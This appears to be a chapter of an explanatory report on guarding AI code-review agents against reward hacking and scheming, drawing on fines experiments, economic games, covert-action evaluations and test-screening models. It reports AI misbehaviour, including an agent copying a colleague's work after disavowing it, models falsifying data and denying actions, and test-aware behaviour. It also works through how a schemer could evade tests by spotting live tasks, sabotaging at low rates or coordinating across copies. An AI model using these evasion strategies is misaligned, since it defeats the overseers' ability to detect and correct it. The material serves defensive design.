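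An agent's stated intentions can also be a poor guide to what it does. After seven rejected protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's submission would misrepresent its abilities and that it would do its own work, but its next command opened the colleague's file.

### One agent, 54 sanctions

CheatBench measures temptation without fines. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied fines in a simulated town where ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Punching or intimidating someone raised an agent's Influence, a score that also affected its pay.

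In the main test of deterrence, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the system sanctioned the offender as soon as it had proof. In one version, a report succeeded with a probability taken from Australian crime statistics (48.6 per cent for intimidation). In the other, a signed record of every action proved any report that matched a real crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran each version five times, for two simulated days.

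The ten runs produced 272 crimes and 57 sanctions. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Anchor's behaviour was strongly influenced by its profile, the written description of identity that each agent receives. The profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as further conflict rather than as a loss. The sanction took away Influence, but Anchor's instructions had given it a different aim, creating conflict, which the sanction may even have served.

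The sanctions were also too small to deter an agent that did care about Influence. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an intimidation gained 80 Influence and a proven report took 210 from the offender. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 with the signed record and 34 without it, both less than the gain. Even with certain proof, deterrence would have required a sanction above about 240 or a reporting rate above 38 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a large enough sanction would have stopped Anchor.

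An earlier experiment in the same town provides better evidence of the cause. Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence, which removed most of the gain from crime. Crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If Anchor had mainly been pursuing Influence, its crimes should have become much rarer. The profile is therefore the more likely cause of the crimes, although six pairs are few given how much individual runs differ.

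The other nine agents may have responded to deterrence. Together they committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. But the prompts also differed. In the first version, agents read that a reported crime might be proven, and in the second, that it always would be.

In the earlier experiment, where agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, the same nine committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with the signed record. Agents reported only about 4 per cent of all crimes in the signed-record runs, so the expected fine was around 9 Influence, compared with a gain of 80. The warning in the prompt probably deterred more crime than the fine did.

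In every run where the system refused all commands to commit crimes, no crimes occurred, though Anchor kept trying. Two of the paper's authors designed the protocol that refuses the commands, so they have an interest in this result. But it hardly depends on their judgement, because a refused command has no effect, whatever the agent's goals. In one run of a variant that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, so a company that closes one loophole may see its reviewers move to another.

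Other simulations are more favourable to penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they believed the punishment was harsher, and another in which costly punishment helped one model's agents keep cooperating.

The company should check its own prompts for anything that has the same effect as Anchor's profile. A reviewer told to keep releases moving may accept a penalty for careless approvals as part of the job.

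### Fines and stakes in economic games

Economic games have exact payoffs, and some have human results for comparison. Most of the published experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. They show ways language models can depart from the theory, but they are weak evidence about the newest agents.

In a public goods game, players put tokens into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by 60 per cent. When all seven shared one pot, a player got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Each round, players also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend a token to take three from another player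 or to give another player one.

The reasoning model o1-mini behaved most like the rational agent that mechanism design assumes. It contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69 per cent of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. It joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, and in one explanation it wrote that contributing nothing maximises its own payoff where nobody can punish. If the company let such a reviewer choose its own work, it might well choose the changes that nobody audits.

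Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment that the game copies. The threat of fines probably doesn't explain this, because the Llama players gave about 16 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Not every reasoning model free-rode. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and contributed about 11 tokens.

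*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using a public goods game played with and without punishment by six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The option to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 in human groups, but it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens in the model groups. This may be because punishment often hit the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, players that contributed more also received clearly more punishment. Audits that blame careful reviewers would have the same fault.

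Teo also kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the name of the sanction. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". Models of other sizes responded differently, so a designer could not have predicted the effect from how harsh the word sounds. The study is one author's working draft on small models, and its program recorded a zero for any punishment decision it could not read.

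Multiplying all payoffs by ten should not change the choices of an agent that treats them rationally. Likewise, multiplying both the effort of reading and the penalty by ten does not change whether the deterrence condition holds. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents' choices stay the same under such scaling, using ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives no penalty and the other receives 10. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

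Huynh and colleagues multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were lower, Mistral Large defected more when they were higher, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Translating the game from English into Vietnamese often reversed a model's behaviour. A company that tests a penalty with small stakes, or in one language, therefore cannot assume that the result will hold with larger stakes or in another language.

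The same models did respond to payoffs in a three-player public goods game. Contributing 10 always left the contributor worse off, but Huynh and colleagues varied the loss from 6.3 down to 0.3 by changing how much the pot grew. The models contributed more when the loss was smaller. Instructions had a stronger effect, since players prompted to be selfish contributed at most 2 per cent of the time.

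Given such differences between models, a designer might want to sort them into types. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) did so in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, using 225 agents that could move between nine districts of a town. Residents were most satisfied in a half-full district and minded slight crowding less than slight emptiness, so one resident could gain from a move that lowered the town's total satisfaction. For example, a resident that left a district of 20 residents for one of 25 would raise its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.98 but reduce the two districts' total from 41.0 to 39.9.

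The prompts asked every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the total. Li and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models "Altruistic Optimizers" because they favoured the total even when this reduced their own satisfaction. They call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists" because these models put themselves first but became more altruistic when the residents shared a message board.

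These types are not fixed enough to serve as the classes of a threat model. A message board changed the egoists' behaviour without changing any payoff, and messages could presumably change a model's behaviour in the opposite direction. An "Altruistic Optimizer" also would not necessarily count as altruistic in the Byzantine-altruistic-rational model, because it might break the protocol to serve the common good.

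### Agents that are rational only up to a point

Language models sometimes deviate even when they have nothing to gain. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that whether agents bid truthfully in such an auction depended on the model.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested four families of models on a procedure that matches students with schools. Students do best by reporting their true preferences, but all four families misreported them under the standard version. These agents were already acting against their own interests, so a fine for misreporting would be the wrong remedy. The paper looks instead at whether simpler choices and better explanations help.

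*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), proposes that designers plan instead for an "LLM-rational" agent, which looks only a limited number of steps ahead and has preferences that depend on its prompt. Both features would change the company's calculations.

Limited lookahead makes distant penalties less effective. In the earlier example, a reviewer with an average of 49 more reviews ahead of it, worth 0.5 each, would lose 24.5 by being replaced, well above the 12.5 needed to deter it. If it considers only its next five reviews, it expects to lose at most 2.5 and skips the reading. Limited lookahead can also help the designer, because an agent that does not reason back from the last round has no reason to stop cooperating in the first. Teo's largest model behaved this way, and in nearly every setting it kept contributing in a round that the prompt described as the last,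 but Teo notes that stronger models in another benchmark do defect at the end.

Preferences that depend on the prompt are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent bidding for computing time values an hour at 8 when its prompt stresses speed and at 5 when it stresses thrift. Both bids are honest, but the agent has no single true value for its bids to reveal. Guo concludes that the standard truthful auctions fail for such agents.

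As a remedy, Guo turns to obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which, whenever an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. An auction with a rising price has this property, because a bidder only has to stay in until the price reaches the bidder's value. A sealed second-price auction lacks it, although it produces the same winner and price when everyone is honest. The rising-price auction helps an agent that reasons badly, but an agent whose value changes with its prompt will still bid differently under different prompts.

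The company could apply the same idea by having its release program count a reviewer's vote only if the reviewer has opened every changed file and answered a question about what the change does. The reviewer would not have to estimate audit rates to see that it gains nothing by skipping the work.

### How well the rational assumption fits

The assumption that agents are rational is better at predicting which loopholes reward-hacking agents will use than how they will respond to a fine. If a loophole lets agents raise their scores without doing the intended work, a designer should expect capable agents to find it and often use it. Five of the nine agents in CheatBench had overall scores of 70 per cent or more. The assumption is less useful for predicting how often agents will use a loophole, since one sentence or a different harness can change the rate severalfold.

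None of these experiments tested a fine large enough to make the offence unprofitable on an agent whose instructions did not encourage the offence. Fines may work on such an agent, but the company has no good evidence that they will.

A fine also needs some way to influence the reviewer. A reviewer that keeps no memory between reviews knows about penalties only from its prompt, where the announcement is one more instruction. Training on audit results changes the model itself, but penalizing a shortcut can teach an agent to hide it instead of giving it up.

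When the company looks for weaknesses, it should therefore assume that all seven reviewers, which share their training, will use any loophole. It should first try to close the loophole, for example by no longer rewarding speed, and should also tell the reviewers plainly to read every file. The company should count a penalty towards the guarantee only if tests have shown that these reviewers respond to it.

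### Checks to run before relying on a penalty

The company can test its reviewers on changes that its engineers already understand, and log which files each reviewer opens. The outcome is the share of votes that a reviewer casts without reading the change. The figures below assume, as before, that reading lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1 and that an audit exposes 80 per cent of votes cast without reading.

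- Vary the penalty. With an audit rate of 10 per cent, announce penalties of 0, 5, 20 and 50. A rational reviewer skips the reading at 0 and 5 and does it at 20 and 50. If the share of unread votes stays the same throughout, the penalty is not affecting the reviewer.
- Vary the audit rate. With the penalty fixed at 20, a rational reviewer starts reading once the rate passes 6.25 per cent. Then compare a 10 per cent rate and a penalty of 20 with a 50 per cent rate and a penalty of 4. The expected loss is 1.6 in both cases, so a reviewer that behaves differently is responding to something other than the expected loss.
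- Vary the wording. Call the same penalty a fine, a fee or a loss of points, and repeat the test in every language the reviewers use. If a change of name matters more than a tenfold change in the penalty, the company should work on its instructions first.
- Remove the penalty and say so. Reviewers that go on reading did not need it.
- Set the grader against the company. Tell a reviewer that its grader likes short reviews while the company wants careful ones, and see which it follows.
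- Change the harness. Repeat the most successful arrangement in the software that the reviewers will actually use.

Distinguishing a 20 per cent rate of unread votes from a 10 per cent rate takes about 200 reviews per setting at the usual statistical standards, and more if the reviews resemble one another. The company should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model or the prompt. The checks can reveal a reviewer that ignores penalties, but a reviewer that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass them all.

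## Scheming agents: strategic, but with unknown aims

A reviewer that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may be a schemer, waiting for a chance to advance a hidden aim, such as when it reviews a change that would switch off the logging of AI agents' actions. A schemer plans ahead and compares outcomes, as mechanism design assumes, but the company doesn't know its aim and so cannot write down its utility function.

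The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model therefore counts a schemer as Byzantine. This is safe, but it ignores most of what the company knows about the schemer. A schemer tends to wait when it expects the company to catch it, cares more about the live software than about test cases, and might accept a good enough offer. A designer who treats the schemer as rational can use these facts, but has to guess the rest of its utility function.

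### What scheming requires

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines schemers as AIs that try to perform well in training so that they, or other AIs, can gain power later. He lists three requirements:

- Situational awareness: the model understands that it is in training and knows what the training rewards.
- Goals that reach beyond the episode, which is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to get good results. The model cares about what happens afterwards.
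- A belief that good performance now will give it, or other AIs, more power to advance those goals later.

A reward-seeking reviewer may meet the first requirement, but it wants high marks for their own sake and needs no goals beyond the episode.

Carlsmith worries about scheming mainly because a very wide variety of goals could motivate it. A model whose goal is freedom from supervision, more computing power or its own survival may do best for now by scoring well in training. This also makes its goal hard to infer, because a model that behaves well for strategic reasons will behave the same way in training whatever its goal is. A reviewer's record of a thousand sound votes is consistent with any of these goals, and also with a reviewer that isn't scheming.

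He also gives reasons to expect less scheming. Good behaviour may not protect a model's goals, because training may keep changing them anyway. The chance to use the power may never come. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's scores, and developers may be able to increase that disadvantage.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than humans and was trained with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long-running tasks. He describes the figure as a gut estimate. It is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it is much too rough for estimating how many of the company's seven reviewers might be schemers.

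### How often models act covertly in tests

Researchers cannot count hidden aims, so they count covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines these as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such actions in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

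They then trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. According to Apollo Research, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The training also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the drop may have occurred because they recognized tests more often, not because their aims improved.

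It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively less often than o3 across 24 test environments, and it showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples. Apollo Research at first thought that GPT-5 might be behaving better because it noticed the tests. But within a single environment, the samples that showed awareness were not consistently more honest, so Apollo no longer considers the overall pattern clear evidence for that explanation, though it cannot rule it out.

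The rates vary widely among newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo in which models labelled data for simulated research on AI welfare. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

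Prompts also make a large difference. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to scheme. The models did not scheme unprompted in a real internal setting, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act as independent agents or gave them a hidden goal. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked.

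Other tests have found behaviour that would matter in a code reviewer. Anthropic describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished a task or denied what it had done, though Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming.

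None of these rates measures scheming. An agent may falsify a label to finish sooner, without any long-term aim, and a schemer that recognised every test would not be counted. The rates also don't show whether several reviewers would misbehave together. If each of the seven independently voted dishonestly on a random 0.17 per cent of changes, five or more would do so on the same change less than once in a trillion. But if they all respond to the same opportunity, five could vote dishonestly on the one change that matters.

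### Scheming as hidden action and hidden information

Rauba and colleagues argue for treating schemers as rational. They consider an agent whose aim may conflict with that of its principal, the person or system that gives it work. If the agent also knows things the principal doesn't and is aware of oversight, they regard scheming as "a rational response to imperfect monitoring".

Rauba and colleagues fit scheming into two standard categories from economics, hidden action and hidden information. A reviewer that approves a harmful change and gives a false reason is taking a hidden action. A reviewer that votes soundly to win a wider role, which it plans to misuse, is hiding information about what type of agent it is, much like a used-car seller who knows the car is faulty. Rauba and colleagues admit that the comparison with economics is loose because an AI signs no contract, and they suggest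 treating deployment as the start of the contract.

Economists have remedies for both problems. An employer can pay a bonus for good results, and the seller of a sound car can offer a warranty. But these remedies require knowing something about what the other side wants. A warranty is informative because the buyer knows that the seller of a faulty car would lose money on repairs. In Myerson's trading example, the mediator knows the two possible values of the object to the seller. A company facing a schemer may not even have a list of the schemer's possible aims.

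Rauba and colleagues also answer the objection that real agents don't maximise utility. They call rationality a deliberate simplification and argue that it fits language-model agents better than people, because developers explicitly train these agents to optimise objectives. That training is a reason to expect agents to calculate well, although the experiments with fines and games found many exceptions. The argument doesn't help the company identify a schemer's aim, since a schemer pursues something other than what its developers intended.

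Restricting what any single release can do, such as preventing it from switching off the logging, requires less knowledge of an agent's motives. The company has to recognise which outcomes are dangerous, but not why an agent might want them.

### Why a recognisable test is worthless

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask what a company can learn from tests if it cannot punish an agent or restrict its actions. In their model, an agent first takes some tests and then, if the company approves, performs one live task. In each test and in the live task, the agent can take a good action or a bad one. An aligned agent prefers the good action and a misaligned agent prefers the bad one, but both care only about the live task.

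If an agent can tell which task is live, no number of tests can distinguish an aligned agent from a misaligned one. Both take the good action in every test, and the misaligned agent takes the bad action as soon as the task is live.

The result changes if the agent can't tell tests from live work and doesn't remember earlier tasks, which is called imperfect recall. This would be an odd assumption about a person, but the company can start an AI reviewer with the same memory each time. The agent can know exactly how the testing scheme works, as long as it doesn't know which stage it has reached.

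Suppose a scheming reviewer gains R = 4 if it takes the bad action on the live task, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets 0 if it never goes live. The company runs N tests and puts the reviewer to work only if it takes the good action in all of them. Because every task looks the same, the reviewer has to choose one probability p of taking the good action and use it throughout. Its expected payoff is

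pᴺ · [(1 − p)·R − p].

The first part is the chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what the live task is then worth. If the reviewer always behaves well, it passes and loses 1. If it always behaves badly, it fails and gets nothing. Its best choice lies in between:

p = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1).

With R = 4, this probability never exceeds 80 per cent, because above that the reviewer would expect to lose by going live.

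| Number of tests | Chance of the good action on each task | Chance of passing every test | Chance of going live and taking the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 64% | 17% | 6% |
| 9 | 72% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 19 | 76% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Uncertainty about the tests helps the company in two ways. Most schemers fail a test, an effect Chen and colleagues call screening. Those that pass behave better on the live task than they would have without tests, which they call disciplining. If an occasional bad action did little harm, the company could set a pass mark below 100 per cent and use a partly disciplined schemer. The harm from a harmful release usually far outweighs the benefit of a good review, so a company reviewing software should aim to screen schemers out.

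To do this, the company only needs to know that the agent cares about live outcomes and roughly how much it stands to gain. With R = 99, a schemer passes 100 tests about 14 per cent of the time, but 1,000 tests only about 0.002 per cent of the time.

An agent with a perfect memory is harder to test. The company can keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99, so that the agent's first task has a 1 per cent chance of being live. With R = 4, a schemer does best to take the bad action immediately, because waiting doesn't improve its chance and risks the loss of 1. The company therefore catches it 99 times in 100.

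For this to work, the company must really put an untested agent on live software one time in 100, but when that draw comes up, it would rather test the agent first. Chen and colleagues prove that if the company cannot commit in advance, it learns nothing useful from testing an agent with perfect memory. A schemer will wait to behave badly until the last possible stage, when it knows that the task must be live, so its earlier good behaviour is no evidence against scheming. If the agent's memory is imperfect, screening works even if the company cannot commit.

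### When an agent can sometimes recognise live work

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to a coding assistant that is given 1,000 tests and then 10,000 live tasks. The company initially considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and rejects it after a single act of sabotage.

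If misaligned assistants sabotaged a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, a clean test record would lower the odds that an assistant is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. A strategic assistant, however, can choose a lower rate. If it gains nothing from honest live work and cannot recognise tests, its best rate is about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, sabotages about ten live tasks. A clean record therefore lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50 to about 27 per cent.

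Kovařík and colleagues then suppose that the assistant occasionally sees something that could appear only in live work, such as a message from a real customer. Its best strategy may be to sabotage only the tasks with such a sign and behave well on the rest. In their model, if nothing in a test reveals that it is a test, a schemer facing 1,000 tests will follow this plan as long as the sign appears in more than one live task in 1,001. If it appears in one in 500, the assistant passes every test and then sabotages about 20 of the 10,000 live tasks, and adding tests does not change this.

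Signs that appear only in tests have a different effect. If most tests contain an obvious mistake by their designers, a task without one is probably live, so a schemer may misbehave on it. It will then sometimes misbehave in a well-made test and fail that test.

Chen and colleagues show that screening with enough tests will catch nearly every schemer even when the tests are imperfectly disguised, provided that every clue an agent might see in live work also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. This condition seems hard to meet, since the UK AI Security Institute found that models could reliably pick out its test scenarios. The company could come closer to meeting it by testing its reviewers on real changes from its own history, including some that turned out to be harmful.

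Another assumption is that the company recognises bad behaviour when it sees it. An honest reviewer that misjudges one change in ten has a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right, so a company that dismissed reviewers after one wrong vote would lose most of its honest ones. If it forgives a few mistakes, a schemer can deliberately cast a few wrong votes without being dismissed. Kovařík and colleagues model this with a third action that serves the agent's aim as well as possible without any risk of detection. A misaligned agent then never fully complies, and tests can reveal only more blatant sabotage.

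### Offering the agent a deal

So far the schemer has preferred not working at all to working honestly. If it gains something from honest work on live tasks, tests become much more effective. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will then make a misaligned agent behave well every time. In the earlier example with R = 4, seven tests would be enough if the good action on the live task were worth 0.5 to the reviewer instead of −1.

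Some AI safety researchers propose offering misaligned agents deals to make honest work more attractive to them. An agent might receive money or computing time in return for working in good faith, revealing its misalignment or reporting misconduct by other agents. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains that these deals are meant for agents that are capable enough to try to seize power but far from certain to succeed. Without a deal, such an agent may see rebellion as its only way to get what it wants.

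Let s be the agent's chance of success if it rebels, G its gain if it succeeds and L its loss if it fails. It complies when the value of complying, V, is at least the expected value of rebelling:

V ≥ s·G − (1 − s)·L.

With G = 100 and L = 10, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of success complies if V is at least 10 − 9 = 1. At a 50 per cent chance, V must be at least 50 − 5 = 45. Below about 9 per cent, the minimum V is negative, so the agent complies even if it gets nothing for doing so.

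The size of the payment also depends on how the agent values partial success. Suppose that getting everything it wants is worth G to the agent, and that complying is worth only what the company pays. If the agent's utility is proportional to its share of resources, it values 1 per cent of them at 1 per cent of G. If its utility grows with the square root of its share, it values the same 1 per cent at 10 per cent of G, so a small payment gives it much more reason to comply.

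| Chance of successful rebellion (s) | Smallest value of complying that is enough | Share the company must offer if utility is proportional to resources | If utility grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 10% | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 17.5 | 17.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 45 | 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 89 | 89% | 79% |

If "everything" means control of the company's servers, even 1 per cent may be more than the company would hand over. If it means control of the world's future, no company can offer 1 per cent. An agent that wants unlimited resources may therefore be impossible to satisfy, while one that wants something modest may be easy to satisfy. It is better to offer a deal early, because each percentage point increase in s adds 1.1 to the value the company has to provide.

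The agent must also believe the promise. If it thinks the company is only 50% likely to pay, the payment must be twice as large. At s = 0.5 that means 90 instead of 45, close to the full value of a successful rebellion. Researchers often deceive models in tests, so an agent has good reason to suspect that an offer is another trick. Transformer describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton that developers adopt formal honesty policies, mark genuine offers with a credible tag and compensate models they have deceived for safety tests. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, which would let them enforce a company's promises. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks these rights would help but are not strictly necessary.

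A company can make honest offers and still use tests that an agent can't recognise, because the tests that Chen and colleagues analyse involve no false statement. It can tell its reviewers that some changes are tests and decline to say which.

It is harder to find out what the agent wants. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, and in some versions also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But payment did not make the difference, at least for this older model, because the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objections with Fish did.

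The company also has to check that the agent does what it agreed to do. The company can verify a report of a hidden flaw by examining the code, but it can't easily verify that a reviewer hasn't sabotaged anything. It could withhold part of the payment until better methods of investigation exist, but this works only if the agent is willing to wait.

Finally, payment may encourage the scheming it is meant to prevent. In an example from Transformer, a developer offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. The condition for a deal also gives an agent a reason to appear more likely to succeed, since raising its apparent chance from 10 to 50 per cent lets it demand 45 times as much. Refusing to pay ransoms makes sense because kidnappers act in order to be paid, but supporters of deals reply that an agent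 with a hidden aim is dangerous whether or not anyone pays it. That is true of an agent that already has the aim when the offer arrives, but later models may learn from their training data that threats are profitable.

The company could instead lower the agent's demand by increasing the penalty. With L = 100, an agent with an even chance of success would comply without payment. Some researchers object to this because AIs may have interests that matter morally, and because they fear what could happen if powerful agents began to threaten one another. The penalty must also be something the agent dislikes, so choosing one requires the same knowledge of the agent's aims as choosing a payment.

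### Treating schemers as arbitrary faults

A designer who treats schemers as arbitrary faults does not need to answer these questions, because the protocol's guarantee does not depend on the schemers' motives. Even if two of the seven reviewers are schemers who work together, turn down every offer and recognise every test, the quorum of five will still prevent contradictory releases.

The bound is the weak point, because a schemer may have a clean record until it acts. A reviewer that fails at random on one change in 10,000 will usually fail on a routine one, but a schemer that votes dishonestly just as rarely can wait for the change that gives it lasting access to the servers. The bound therefore has to hold on the most tempting change the reviewers will ever see, which may be unlike anything in their test history.

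### Seven copies with one hidden aim

If all seven reviewers run on one model and that model has a hidden aim, all seven have it. The number of schemers is therefore either zero or seven. A fault bound of two is useless here because it is unnecessary with zero schemers and far too low with seven.

Suppose the company estimates a 5 per cent chance that any given model is a schemer. With seven models whose aims are independent, the chance that more than two are schemers is about 0.4 per cent. With seven copies of one model, it is 5 per cent. The expected number of schemers is 0.35 in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

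The copies don't need to communicate, because each reads the same proposed change, recognises the same opportunity and votes to approve. The results on coalitions don't protect against this, since none of their thresholds allows for a coalition of all seven agents.

Copies might still fail to cooperate if each one cares only about itself. A copy that wants only its own continued operation gains little from another copy's success, and it might report the others for a reward. If the copies instead share an aim about the outside world, any copy that achieves it succeeds for all seven. In a deal, a single payment towards that shared aim could satisfy every copy, while selfish copies would each want their own. Transformer also asks whether an agreement with one instance of a model binds the others. A company that doesn't know the copies' aim has to plan for them to cooperate.

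Using several models makes the bound easier to defend. If no more than two of the seven reviewers run on the same model, a single scheming model accounts for at most two faults. With four models, three running two reviewers each and the fourth running one, more than two faults would require at least two scheming models. If each model has a 5 per cent chance of scheming and their aims are independent, the chance that at least two are scheming is 1.4 per cent.

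This independence is uncertain, however. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that AIs will have similar values by default, or that AIs with different values will coordinate. Of several scenarios he considers more speculative than the usual account of scheming, in which a model protects its own goals, these two worry him most. Developers who use similar data and training methods may produce AIs with similar aims, just as separate programming teams made the same mistakes.

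Copies do have one advantage, because testing any copy tests them all. A company that can afford 1,000 tests may spend them all on one model, or about 143 on each of seven. In Chen and colleagues' model with R = 99, a schemer passes 1,000 tests about twice in 100,000 attempts but passes 143 about 9 per cent of the time. A company therefore needs a larger testing budget to screen each model in a mixed group as well as it could screen a single model. If the models can recognise the tests, more testing does not help, and the mix of models is the company's main protection against a hidden aim that controls five votes.

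## Choosing the assumptions and setting the numbers for one design

A reviewer that misreads code, one that skips it for good marks and one that is waiting to act on a hidden aim can all have the same voting record. The company therefore can't choose its threat model by first finding out which kind of agent it has. It can instead choose an assumption for each way a release might go wrong, in this order:

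1. List the deviations that matter. Start from outcomes the company cannot accept and work back to the acts that could cause them, including acts outside the rules, such as editing the audit records.
2. For each deviation, write down who gains and whether the company knows what the gain is worth to them. If it doesn't know, or if nobody gains, treat the deviation as an arbitrary fault.
3. Write down where a penalty could land: on the agent, on the operator that supplies or runs it, or on nobody.
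4. Decide what must hold whatever the motive, and enforce it with ordinary code.
5. Set the number of agents, the quorum, the audit rate and the penalty.
6. Repeat the tests behind these numbers whenever a model, a prompt or a shared tool changes.

Suppose outside suppliers provide the seven reviewers and keep them running. The company might then fill in the first three steps like this.

| Deviation | Who gains | Does the company know the gain? | Where a penalty can land |
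|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer misreads a time limit and approves the change | Nobody | There is none | The supplier, for poor testing |
| A reviewer skips the reading to keep its marks high | The reviewer | Roughly, if tests show that it pursues marks | The reviewer if it responds to penalties, otherwise the supplier |
| A reviewer obeys an instruction that an outsider hid in a code comment | The outsider | No | Usually nobody |
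| A reviewer approves a change that switches off logging, to escape supervision | The reviewer and any copies that share its aim | No | The supplier, after the event |
| A supplier quietly substitutes a cheaper model | The supplier | Yes, in money | The supplier |

Only the skipped reading and the cheaper model are rational deviations. The design has to withstand the other three without relying on penalties to deter them.

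### How slashing works

Blockchains are useful for studying the effects of penalties because their designers have combined both assumptions with real money at stake. On Ethereum, one of the largest, anyone who deposits 32 units of its currency, ether (ETH), can run a validator, a program that proposes blocks of transactions and votes on them. A block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the deposits vote for it, which is the classical quorum for arbitrary faults. The network also destroys part of a validator's deposit and expels the validator on proof that it broke certain rules, which is called slashing.

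*Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) distinguishes slashing from Ethereum's milder penalties for being offline or casting a mistaken vote, faults that are unlikely to be malicious. Slashing applies to contradictions, such as proposing two different blocks for the same position or signing two conflicting votes. A validator that submits proof of the contradiction earns a reward.

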